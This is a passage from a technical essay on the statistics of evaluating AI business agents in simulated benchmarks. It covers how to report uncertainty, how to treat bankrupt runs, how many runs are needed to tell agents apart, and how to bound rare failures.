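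Picking the highest score also tends to favor lucky measurements. AGENT4SCI limits this by scoring the finished models on test data that the agents could not see. But if a team then picks the best of several runs by their test scores, it needs fresh data to find out how well that run's model performs.

The conditions for using best of *k* rarely hold for real businesses. Claude's best business lost $95, but an owner who started all five to find it would have lost $1,013 in total.

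### What does the ± mean?

The ± in a result such as GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 ± $1,074 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten runs in Business Arena, these three measures are about $66,600, $21,100 and $47,700, respectively. Pan and colleagues label the figures they publish to show which measure they used.

The ± on the Andon Labs leaderboard is unlabelled, and the available clues to its meaning conflict, with neither being conclusive. The graphs in Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench paper use one standard deviation, which suggests the same for the successor. But Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a page about a different Andon Labs benchmark in which agents draw floor plans from photographs, takes a standard error from that benchmark's leaderboard.

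With five runs, the standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24 times the standard error, so reading a figure as one rather than the other leads to quite different conclusions.

| Quantity | If ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: standard deviation of single runs | $1,074 | $2,402 |
| GPT-6 Astra: standard error of the mean | $480 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5: lowest result that any of the five runs could have had | about $7,000 | about $1,800 |
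| Astra's lead over Opus 5, divided by its standard error | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The last row is the $4,333 difference between the two means divided by its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Astra's lead over the second-place model on that leaderboard is very unlikely to be luck on the first reading, but it could be on the second. The third row matters more to someone who wants to avoid a bad year, because under one reading none of Opus 5's five runs can have ended below $7,000, but under the other, one could have made only $1,300. Adding one word to the leaderboard would show which reading is correct.

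Even a labelled ± can mislead when results are lopsided. DeepSeek V4 Pro's mean and standard deviation in Business Arena were $40,804 ± $46,130. This suggests a range from below zero to about $87,000, but nine of its ten runs ended under $80,000.

### What to do with bankrupt runs

An evaluator has to decide what value to assign to a bankrupt run before calculating a mean, median or worst case. The most misleading choice is to leave the run out. If Fan and colleagues had left GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs out of the E-Commerce Bench results, the model's mean would have risen by about two thirds. It would have moved from third place to second, ahead of Claude Fable 5, which never went bankrupt.

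Some benchmarks give every failed run a zero. Han and colleagues do this in EnterpriseArena, and Li and colleagues do much the same in ORAgentBench, where a plan that breaks any hard constraint gets no credit. With this rule, the mean splits neatly into two parts:

mean = share of runs that survive × mean of the surviving runs

GLM-5's mean in EnterpriseArena is about $29.2 million, which is its 20% survival rate multiplied by the $146 million it averaged in the runs it survived. Reporting the survival rate and the surviving-run average separately is more useful than reporting only their product, since an agent that always survived and earned $29.2 million would have the same mean.

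A score of zero is too low for a company that still has valuable stock and too high for one that has debts. Business Arena instead estimates what each shop would be worth if it closed. Pan and colleagues count cash in full, money held in escrow or owed by customers at 97%, and stock at 85% of its cost, then subtract unpaid bills and loans. The result can be negative, which is closer to what a real owner would face, although an owner with limited liability might not have to pay all the debts.

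A graph of average results over time also has to account for runs that end early. If three shops have $1,000 each and two have $100 each, the average is $640. If the two poorer shops then close and the graph averages only the open ones, the line jumps to $1,000 although no shop has earned anything. Carrying each closed shop forward at its final value avoids the jump. The original Vending-Bench stops each run after 2,000 messages, which different runs reach on different days, so later points on such a graph may represent fewer runs.

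A filter can also remove whole models. On the Vending-Bench 2 page, a chart comparing the progress of Chinese and Western models includes only profitable models. Excluding the rest probably has little effect on a trend line through the record-holders, but readers can't tell from the chart how often models fail.

### Precedents from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, faced a similar choice earlier. Training the same agent twice can give very different results, and many papers reported only a few training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) criticized both the mean and the median. A few tasks with very high scores can dominate the mean, and the median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on almost half the tasks.

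"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of results and averages the rest. It also recommends confidence intervals and performance profiles, which are curves showing the share of runs that scored above each possible threshold. In MMM-Bench, three of Claude's businesses lost less than $150, compared with one of Gemini's. All of Gemini's lost less than $350, compared with four of Claude's. The two models' performance profiles therefore cross between those two thresholds.

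The interquartile mean is steadier than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But with five runs it discards roughly the best and the worst, which for Claude removes the funeral-business run and leaves an average loss of about $138. Dropping the extremes is reasonable for comparing training methods, because a researcher can discard a badly trained agent and train another, but it can leave out losses that a shop owner would have to bear.

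*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) proposed expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, as one of several measures of reliability. The paper applied it both to repeated training and to repeated runs of a trained agent. The second case is closer to a language model running the same shop several times.

### Ranking, discovery and dependability

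The choice of summary depends partly on how a bad run affects the person or organization using the agent. A company that runs hundreds of independent shops can offset bad runs with good ones, so it should care mostly about the mean. A laboratory looking for a better scientific model can discard its failures and keep the best run. Someone with a single shop can't discard a bad run or offset it with others.

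The mean also suits a general ranking because it uses every run, doesn't shift systematically with the number of runs, and can be reported with a standard error. Its main weakness is that occasional large profits can give an agent a high rank. Pan and colleagues rank their models by the mean, but they write that a useful business agent must preserve its capital consistently and not rely on a few exceptional runs to offset frequent losses. By that standard, the four models that kept their stake in all ten runs have a better claim to the top rank than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest mean.

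Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing the average together with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Backlund and Petersson would consider Vending-Bench saturated only when models reach a high net worth with low variance between runs.

Ranking agents by their worst runs alone would be a mistake at the usual sample sizes, because the minimum of five runs depends entirely on one of them. MMM-Bench's figures could easily have been reversed if Claude had tried a different fifth idea. The worst run is most useful as a case to investigate, because evaluators can learn from its record what went wrong and whether it could happen again.

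With five or ten runs, it is best to print every result, which takes one line per model and lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. The table below uses MMM-Bench to show the minimum that should accompany this list. Evaluators should also state what differed between runs. In MMM-Bench, the business idea, the customers and the model's sampling all varied.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
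|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean profit | −$89 | −$203 | −$256 |
| Standard deviation of single runs | $95 | $171 | $73 |
| Median profit | −$64 | −$134 | −$273 |
| Average of the worst two runs | −$168 | −$340 | −$307 |
| Worst run | −$254 | −$503 | −$311 |
| Runs that lost money | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs that lost the whole stake | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Profit from doing nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

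## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena with a mean of $188,488 over ten runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $168,867. That order could easily reverse if Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment, and confirming a gap of this size would take about 136 runs of each model. Yet ten runs were enough to show that both beat 12 of the other 13 models.

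### The uncertainty of a mean

If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, each run has a variance of σ². The variances of independent runs add up, so the sum of *n* runs has a variance of *n*σ². The mean is that sum divided by *n*, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the mean = *n*σ² / *n*² = σ² / *n*

The standard error of the mean is σ/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard error is about $21,100 for Gemini's ten runs and $14,900 for Sol's.

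Much of the current advice on applying this to language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The paper recommends reporting the standard error next to every mean and calculating a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals should contain the true mean if the method has its stated coverage.

The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve and suits tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. With only a few runs, the measured standard deviation *s* could be far from the true one, so the interval has to be wider. Student's *t* distribution supplies the larger multiplier, which depends on the number of runs:

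mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

| Runs | Multiplier *t* | Distance from the mean to each end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 standard deviations |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval's width, and halving it again takes about eight more runs. Gemini's interval is about $140,800 to $236,200, and Sol's is $135,100 to $202,600.

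These intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between two means is statistically significant, as it barely is for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 in Business Arena. The right approach is to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

### Confirming a gap of $19,600

The variances of two independent means add up too, so the standard error of the gap between Gemini and Sol is

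√(66,641²/10 + 47,185²/10) ≈ $25,800

The gap of $19,621 is 0.76 standard errors. Welch's version of the *t*-test, which allows the two agents to have different standard deviations, gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −$35,000 to +$74,000. Sol could therefore be the better model in this market by a wide margin. Even if the measured means and standard deviations were exactly right, Sol would win about 22% of contests with ten runs per agent and about 41% of contests with one run per agent.

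An evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. At the 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good agents fail this test, and look different, 5% of the time. If the true difference δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would exceed the threshold only half the time, because measurements fall on either side of the truth. For an 80% chance of detection, called 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

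δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(σ_A² + σ_B²) / *n*]

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs of each agent:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

For Gemini and Sol, this is 7.84 × (66,641² + 47,185²) / 19,621² ≈ 136. Miller's own formula also covers tests with many questions and reduces to this one for a single task.

| Business Arena pair | Gap between means | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 | $880 | about 23,900 |
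| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | $4,663 | about 1,220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | $19,621 | 136 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | $38,252 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | $51,386 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 | $167,632 | 2 |

The formula treats the standard deviations as known, so it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. Adding one run per agent roughly corrects this.

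A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats the measured gap as the true gap, even though the measurement is uncertain. If the true gap were $40,000, 33 runs of each model would be enough, but if it were $10,000, each would need 523. The smallest gap that would change a decision is a better input. A buyer who would pick the cheaper model unless the other earned at least $40,000 more needs only 33 runs of each, not 136.

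With too few runs, the differences that reach statistical significance also tend to be exaggerated. If the true gap is $19,621, ten runs of each model have only about a 12% chance of producing a significant result. A measured gap in Gemini's favor would have to be at least $51,000 to be significant, which is more than two and a half times the true gap.

Coding agents have the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding software with open-weight models, and found that when two pairings that share a model get three runs each, the weaker one scores higher 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the widest gap between any two pairings would take about 20 runs of each, and detecting the widest gap between two that share a model would take about 66 of each. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine full passes per agent to detect a typical two-point improvement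 on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, reports simulated results for an easy comparison and a hard one. Fifty rounds are easily enough to distinguish a forecasting agent from random guessing. Distinguishing it from the market's consensus forecast, where the simulated differences are about twenty to fifty times smaller, would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

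### Why ten runs still rank the field well

Pan and colleagues call their ten-run means reliable, and for the ranking as a whole they are right. Their argument uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between models. They treat each score as an overall average, plus a lasting amount for the model, plus chance in that run. For a mean of *k* runs, the intraclass correlation is

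σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within / *k*)

Based on the published figures, the standard deviation is about $50,300 for lasting differences between the 15 models and about $38,800 for runs of the same model. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.626 for a single run, 0.893 for a mean of five runs and 0.944 for a mean of ten. Averaging n runs divides the run-to-run variance by n but leaves the variance between models unchanged, so the first few runs bring most of the improvement.

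The same number is the expected correlation between two independent sets of *k*-run means. To check this, Pan and colleagues randomly split each model's ten runs into two groups of five 50,000 times, ranking the models separately with each group. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, close to the predicted 0.893. The same three models took the top three places in 98.7% of the splits.

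These reassuring figures are compatible with the estimate of 136 runs because they measure different things. The intraclass correlation compares run-to-run variation with the spread across all the agents, where the best mean is nine times the worst. Welch's test, applied to the published means and standard deviations, finds a significant difference at the 5% level in 74 of the 105 possible pairs, though a few could be false positives. But among the 14 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking, it separates only Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The boundary between the top three and the rest falls between these two, which is why the same three agents lead in nearly every split.

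The ten runs provide almost no information about the order within the group. If only Gemini, Sol and Fable 5 had been tested, the estimated variance between models would have been negative, which by convention counts as an intraclass correlation of zero, because their means are closer together than chance alone would typically put them. Adding some very weak models to a benchmark can therefore raise its intraclass correlation without making it any better for telling the strong ones apart.

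Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation differently, applying it to the tasks in a benchmark to measure how much of the variation in one agent's results comes from some tasks being harder than others. A low value means that the agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on another. For GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, the value was 0.304, so about 70% of the variation came from the agent's inconsistency. GPT-5 reached 0.629 on the same questions, with an accuracy of 44.2% compared with GPT-4o's 6.6%.

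In experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues, estimates of the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and needed at least 32 for complex reasoning. When a developer replaces one agent with another, whether a gain in accuracy is real depends on its size relative to its standard error, and an agent can become more accurate on average while becoming less predictable. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a gain is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises as well.

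### Lopsided results

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the means of many independent results follow a bell curve even if the single results do not. Five runs can be too few for this. GPT-5.5's five runs in E-Commerce Bench, two of which ended in bankruptcy, give a 95% *t*-interval from −¥153,000 to ¥1,557,000. The lower end makes no sense, because the bankrupt runs ended only about ¥10,500 in debt.

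In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but argue that these intervals usually understate the uncertainty in small benchmarks. This warning applies especially to evaluations with only a handful of simulated businesses.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws five results at random from the five that occurred, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After doing this thousands of times, it reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, and it can't produce a debt larger than any that occurred. But with five runs its interval is typically only about 63% as wide as the *t*-interval, which makes false alarms more likely. It also can't include outcomes that didn't occur in the runs, so if none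 of the five went bankrupt, no resample will contain a bankruptcy.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or statistic is complicated. In their research on reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer examined the bootstrap's false positives in small samples and preferred Welch's test (cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

A permutation test avoids both problems when the question is only whether two agents differ. It pools the results and divides them into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way. The *p*-value is the fraction of divisions in which the groups' means are at least as far apart as the agents' actual means. With five runs of each agent there are 252 divisions. With three runs there are only 20, and even if every run of one agent beats every run of the other, 2 of the 20 are that extreme. The lowest possible *p*-value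 is then 10%, so the test needs at least four runs of each agent to reach the 5% level.

HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is designed partly for agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate related quantities together, so data from similar agents or tasks help estimate the performance of an agent with few runs. This can stabilize a noisy estimate, but the result then depends on how similar the evaluator assumes the agents or tasks are.

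### Giving both agents the same market

Two agents can be compared more precisely if they face the same random events. Suppose that demand is unusually strong under one world seed. If only one agent plays that seed, it gains an unfair advantage, but if both play it, most of the advantage cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the two agents' average results on a given seed. With one run of each agent per seed, the variance of the difference is

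σ_A² + σ_B² + Var(*x*_A) + Var(*x*_B) − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)

Pairing reduces the variance by the last term, the covariance, which is large when both agents do well in the same markets. Miller calls this reduction "free" for question-and-answer tests, because two models usually do badly on the same questions. In an example with a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

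Pairing often saves fewer runs for business agents, because it doesn't cancel the randomness in each agent's own sampling. In an invented example, suppose that changing the seed shifts each agent's average with a standard deviation of $20,000, that the two agents' shifts have a correlation of 0.8, and that repeated runs on one seed have a standard deviation of $40,000. Pairing then reduces the number of runs needed by 16%. If the standard deviation of repeated runs were only $10,000, the reduction would be 64%.

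Pairing works best with scripted strategies, because they don't sample. Pan and colleagues tested several on ten matched seeds. A strategy that responded to real incidents averaged only about $3,600 more than one that ignored them, but it won on eight of the ten seeds. This result is suggestive, since two equally good strategies would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. A strategy that chased misleading signals lost on all ten seeds, which is convincing because equally good strategies would split ten to nil only 0.2% of the time.

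A seed produces the same events for both agents only if the simulator uses a separate random number sequence for each kind of event. If demand, deliveries and disruptions share one sequence, a single extra order by one agent can shift every later draw.

Yan and colleagues used pairing to measure how agents affect their rivals in CEO Arena. They replaced one agent with a fixed set of rules, kept the company and seed the same, and recorded how each rival's result changed. This gave 56 effects of one agent on another, each observed five times, from three seeds and two repeats. They describe four of the effects as relatively stable because the mean was larger than the standard deviation. However, with five independent observations, an effect of zero would pass that test about 9% of the time, so about five of the 56 would pass by chance if all the true effects were zero. The observations are not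 fully independent, so this comparison is rough, but the four effects are better read as ideas to test than as findings.

### New worlds or more repeats

An evaluator who can afford 30 runs of an agent could do all of them on one seed or spread them over many. If there are *W* worlds with *R* runs in each, the mean has a variance of

σ²_world / *W* + σ²_run / (*W* × *R*)

where σ_world is the standard deviation of the agent's true average between worlds, and σ_run is the standard deviation between repeats in one world. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks only when the evaluator adds worlds. With the invented figures above, 30 runs give these standard errors:

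| Worlds | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $21,300 |
| 3 | 10 | $13,700 |
| 10 | 3 | $9,700 |
| 15 | 2 | $8,900 |
| 30 | 1 | $8,200 |

If the evaluator wants to know how the agent does in this kind of market in general, even a million runs in one world would leave a standard error of $20,000. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same formula for tasks and attempts. In their example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Miller finds a similar limit on the benefit of repeating questions. When question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

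METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines estimates of an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model fails half the time. METR, a research organization, typically runs each model eight times on each of about 230 tasks. It calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts. The choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and often makes the interval stretch from half the estimate to double it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7.

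More attempts at the same tasks can't help if the tasks are too short to test the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks for this reason.

New seeds usually take much less work to produce than new tasks, since the evaluator only has to change a number. Running each of many seeds once gives the most precise average, but the evaluator can't then tell bad markets from bad luck. Running each of 15 seeds twice makes that possible, and it raises the standard error in the example above by only about 10%.

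The analysis then has to treat the seed as the unit. Ten runs on each of three seeds make 30 runs but only three markets, and an interval based on three seed averages needs the multiplier of 4.30. Miller makes the same point about groups of related questions. On one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

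Repeating runs in one world is better when that world is the one that matters, such as a company's simulation of its own warehouse. But we can't tell from Business Arena's ten runs whether Gemini would lead on another seed, and a new seed changes only a simulation's events, not its rules. Gemini came first in Business Arena and fourteenth in E-Commerce Bench, and no number of runs in only one of the simulations would have revealed that difference.

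### What the runs cost

In September 2026, one run of Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year, cost Andon Labs $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Six runs therefore cost $624 with Sol and would cost $4,860 with Astra.

Astra's mean balance was $1,087 higher than Sol's. Andon Labs has not published a spread for Sol, so the number of runs needed to confirm this gap is uncertain. The following estimates assume that Sol varies as much as Astra. If Astra's published ± of $1,074 is a standard deviation, confirming the gap would take 16 runs of each model and cost about $14,600. If it is a standard error, it would take 77 runs of each and cost about $70,400.

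Equal numbers of runs are not the cheapest design when one model costs much more than the other. The best ratio is

*n*_A / *n*_B = (σ_A / σ_B) × √(cost of B / cost of A)

Under the less favorable reading, 145 runs of Sol and 52 of Astra would cost about $57,200 and give the same statistical power as 77 runs of each.

Few evaluators will spend that much to learn which of two models earns 7% more in a simulated vending business, and official guidance doesn't require them to. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network that includes the UK and the US, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing the numbers of test items and trials. It doesn't cover long agent tasks and refers readers elsewhere for them.

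### When a few runs are enough, and when to stop

A few runs are enough when the gap is very large. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, so it is clear without a power calculation which is better at the task. One run can also prove that an outcome, such as a profitable year, is possible, but it can't show how often that outcome occurs. Estimating how often an agent is ruined takes far more runs than comparing means.

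Exploratory work can use few runs if it draws only modest conclusions. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues ran their market simulation many times with simple rules in place of language models and based their statistical claims on those runs. They ran it fewer times with language models, mainly to read the agents' reasoning and check whether effects went in the same direction.

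Reporting the smallest gain a study could reliably detect also helps readers interpret its results. Lehmann and Vahdati measured an average gain of 2.80 points when models revised their own scaffolds, but they report that their 27 independent attempts could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. The study therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit. Detecting a true gain of 2.80 points would have taken about 145 attempts.

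Evaluators can save runs by looking at the results partway through, but they need a rule for when to stop. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two identical agents about 14% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, which medical trials often use, keeps that rate at 5% by setting a stricter threshold for early looks. With one look halfway and another at the end, the thresholds are about 2.80 and 1.98 standard errors, or slightly more for small samples.

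Suppose Pan and colleagues had planned 20 runs of each model and checked the results after ten. GPT-5.6 Sol was then about 4.0 standard errors ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have stopped comparing those two. Gemini led Sol by 0.76 standard errors. If that trend had continued, ten more runs of each would have had only about a 10% chance of producing a significant result. That is a good reason to stop this comparison too and report the two models as indistinguishable.

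An evaluator can also give more of the runs to models whose scores are still close. Business Arena used 150 runs, ten for each of 15 models. With five runs per model, the same three models almost always came out on top. An evaluator interested only in the top could therefore have given every model five runs and divided the other 75 among those three, for 30 each. This would have reduced the standard error of the gap between Gemini and Sol from about $25,800 to $14,900, though a gap of $19,600 would still have been too small to confirm.

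## What can a few runs say about rare disasters?

If an agent goes bankrupt in one run out of ten, an evaluator who runs it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no bankruptcy, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With ten runs, the chance is still 35%. Ten runs per model were enough to rank most of the models in Business Arena by average profit, but they are too few to estimate how often a rare failure happens.

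### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that runs are independent and that each one fails with probability *p*. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
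| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Each GPT-6 Astra run in Vending-Bench 2 cost $810 in API fees, so 299 runs would cost about $242,000. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a company with 100 shops, which would have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Four of the 15 models in Business Arena didn't lose money in any of their ten runs. Their true loss rates could be close to zero, but ten runs without a loss can't rule out a rate as high as 26%. These results are also weak evidence that the four models are safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost money in one run and could have a loss rate as high as 39%. An agent that loses money 10% of the time would still get through about a third of ten-run tests without a loss.

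The 26% limit applies to a model chosen before the test. If all 15 models had a loss rate of 26%, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them kept its stake in all ten runs. For the limits to hold for all 15 models at once with 95% confidence, the limit for a model that kept its stake in every run has to rise to about 43%.

A similar problem arises when a developer fixes an agent after each failure and restarts the count. With enough restarts, even an agent that often fails will eventually have 59 clean runs in a row.

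An agent with a clean record may also still fail in a way nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on the chance that an agent's next session will show a new kind of failure. Its method builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates that chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. In an invented example, if 200 sessions reveal twelve kinds of failure, six of them only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

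The limit stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, it was lower than a standard Good–Turing limit, which is valid for only one check. The method assumes that the test tasks resemble those in deployment or differ from them in a known way. It also counts every new kind of failure equally, regardless of how much damage it does.

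### Why the limit may not hold after deployment

In CEO Arena, four of the eight language-model agents never went bankrupt in 24 results each. If those results were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on each agent's bankruptcy rate would be 12%. But Yan and colleagues used only three world seeds, and most of the rivals stayed the same from one line-up to the next. At the extreme, if all of an agent's results on a seed were bound to be the same, the 24 results would count as only three, and the limit would be 63%.

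The thousands of decisions within a run don't count as separate observations either. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a statistical guarantee for agents whose steps may depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. With *n* runs, the guaranteed average risk can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), or about 9% for ten clean runs. This is lower than the 26% limit because it is an average over repeated tests, while the 26% limit holds with 95% confidence.

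Deployment usually lasts longer than a test. A run that kept its stake did not end in ruin, so the four clean records in Business Arena also put an upper bound of 26% on the risk of ruin per 30-day run. If the daily risk stayed constant, that bound would rise to 97% over a year. Lowering the yearly bound to 5% would take about 710 clean 30-day runs, or about 59 years of simulated time.

Every Business Arena run also took place in the same market, so a clean record there may not hold under other conditions. GPT-5.5 had one of the clean records but went bankrupt in two of five runs in E-Commerce Bench.

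A model update can make earlier runs irrelevant. An agent that accumulates memory also changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that agents weaken the link between test results and later behavior. They propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires.

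### Near-failures in the record

A count of bankruptcies records only one fact about each run, but the run's full record can show how close it came to failing. In E-Commerce Bench, 17 of the 90 runs had a negative bank balance on at least one morning, and ten of those went bankrupt. The ruin rate can therefore be split into two parts:

P(ruin) = P(overdrawn) × P(ruin, if overdrawn)

10/90 = 17/90 × 10/17

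An agent that never goes bankrupt may still start some mornings overdrawn, and an evaluator can measure that. GPT-5.5 ran out of cash on day 19 of one Business Arena run and then recovered. If that was one of its ten scored runs, it is counted the same way in the loss total as a run that never came close to running out of cash.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes near-failures in its grading. It plants faults in an agent's environment and grades each run twice, once for success and once for specific failures in the databases, API calls and messages. For example, an agent may repeat an order after an error without checking whether the first one went through. The grader records a duplicate if both orders take effect, but it still records an unverified retry if only one does, because the agent avoided the duplicate only by luck.

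Near-failures help predict real failures only when both have the same causes. A falling bank balance, for example, does not help predict a single ruinous contract. A model's uncertainty may also appear too late to serve as a warning. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents doing long research tasks and compared their confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the task. Final-step confidence was 15 percentage points higher than the earlier average in correct attempts and 6 points lower in incorrect ones, but early uncertainty did not reliably predict failure.

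An agent may also fail to recover after a warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs they studied, but that no response removed the deviation's effects.

### Difficult states and adverse worlds

An evaluator can study recovery with less compute by restarting many times from a saved state in which the agent is already in trouble. Pan and colleagues list reusable tests of difficult states as one use of their save-and-restart software.

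Suppose one of ten runs reaches a cash crisis, and 10 of 50 restarts from that crisis end in ruin (invented figures). The estimated overall ruin rate is 10% × 20% = 2%. But one crisis in ten runs is compatible with a true crisis rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the ruin rate could be from about 0.05% to 9%, even if the 20% were exact. More restarts would not narrow this range, because they don't measure how often the agent gets into a crisis. That crisis may also not be typical of others.

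Another approach is to make the world itself more hostile, with a slump in demand or a supplier that fails to deliver. Suppose 2% of real markets have a severe slump, and an evaluator runs an agent 20 times with a slump and 20 times without (again, invented figures). If eight of the slump runs and none of the others end in ruin, the estimate is

0.02 × 8/20 + 0.98 × 0/20 = 0.8%

Forty ordinary runs would probably have included no slump or only one. But the 2% figure has to come from outside the simulation, and the 20 clean runs are still consistent with a ruin rate of up to 14% in normal markets. A stress test therefore gives good information about the danger its designer chose but little about other dangers.

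A planted danger also has no effect if the agent never encounters it, so *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* records how often each planted cue reached the agent. When an agent encounters the danger, its response can be informative even if the business survives. Pan and colleagues compared two models' responses to the same tariff shock. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, paused sales to the US, and reopened them on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the route without checking the tariff and sold at a loss.

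### Making failures more frequent

Splitting methods start from ordinary runs and make extra copies of those that seem headed for failure. Suppose 100 shops each start with a weight of 1/100, and after a month four are nearly out of cash. The evaluator replaces those four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 4/100. The evaluator also reduces the other 96 shops to 50, which share the remaining 96/100. If ten of the 50 copies later go bankrupt and none of the other shops do, the estimated bankruptcy rate is 10 × 0.04/50 = 0.8%.

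*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often a small model writes a toxic story. The estimate is correct on average whatever signal is used to choose which texts to copy, but its precision depends heavily on that signal. The better signals, which used the model's internal activity early in the story, made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With only a toxicity score for the unfinished text, it was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and with random grouping it was 0.18 times as efficient.

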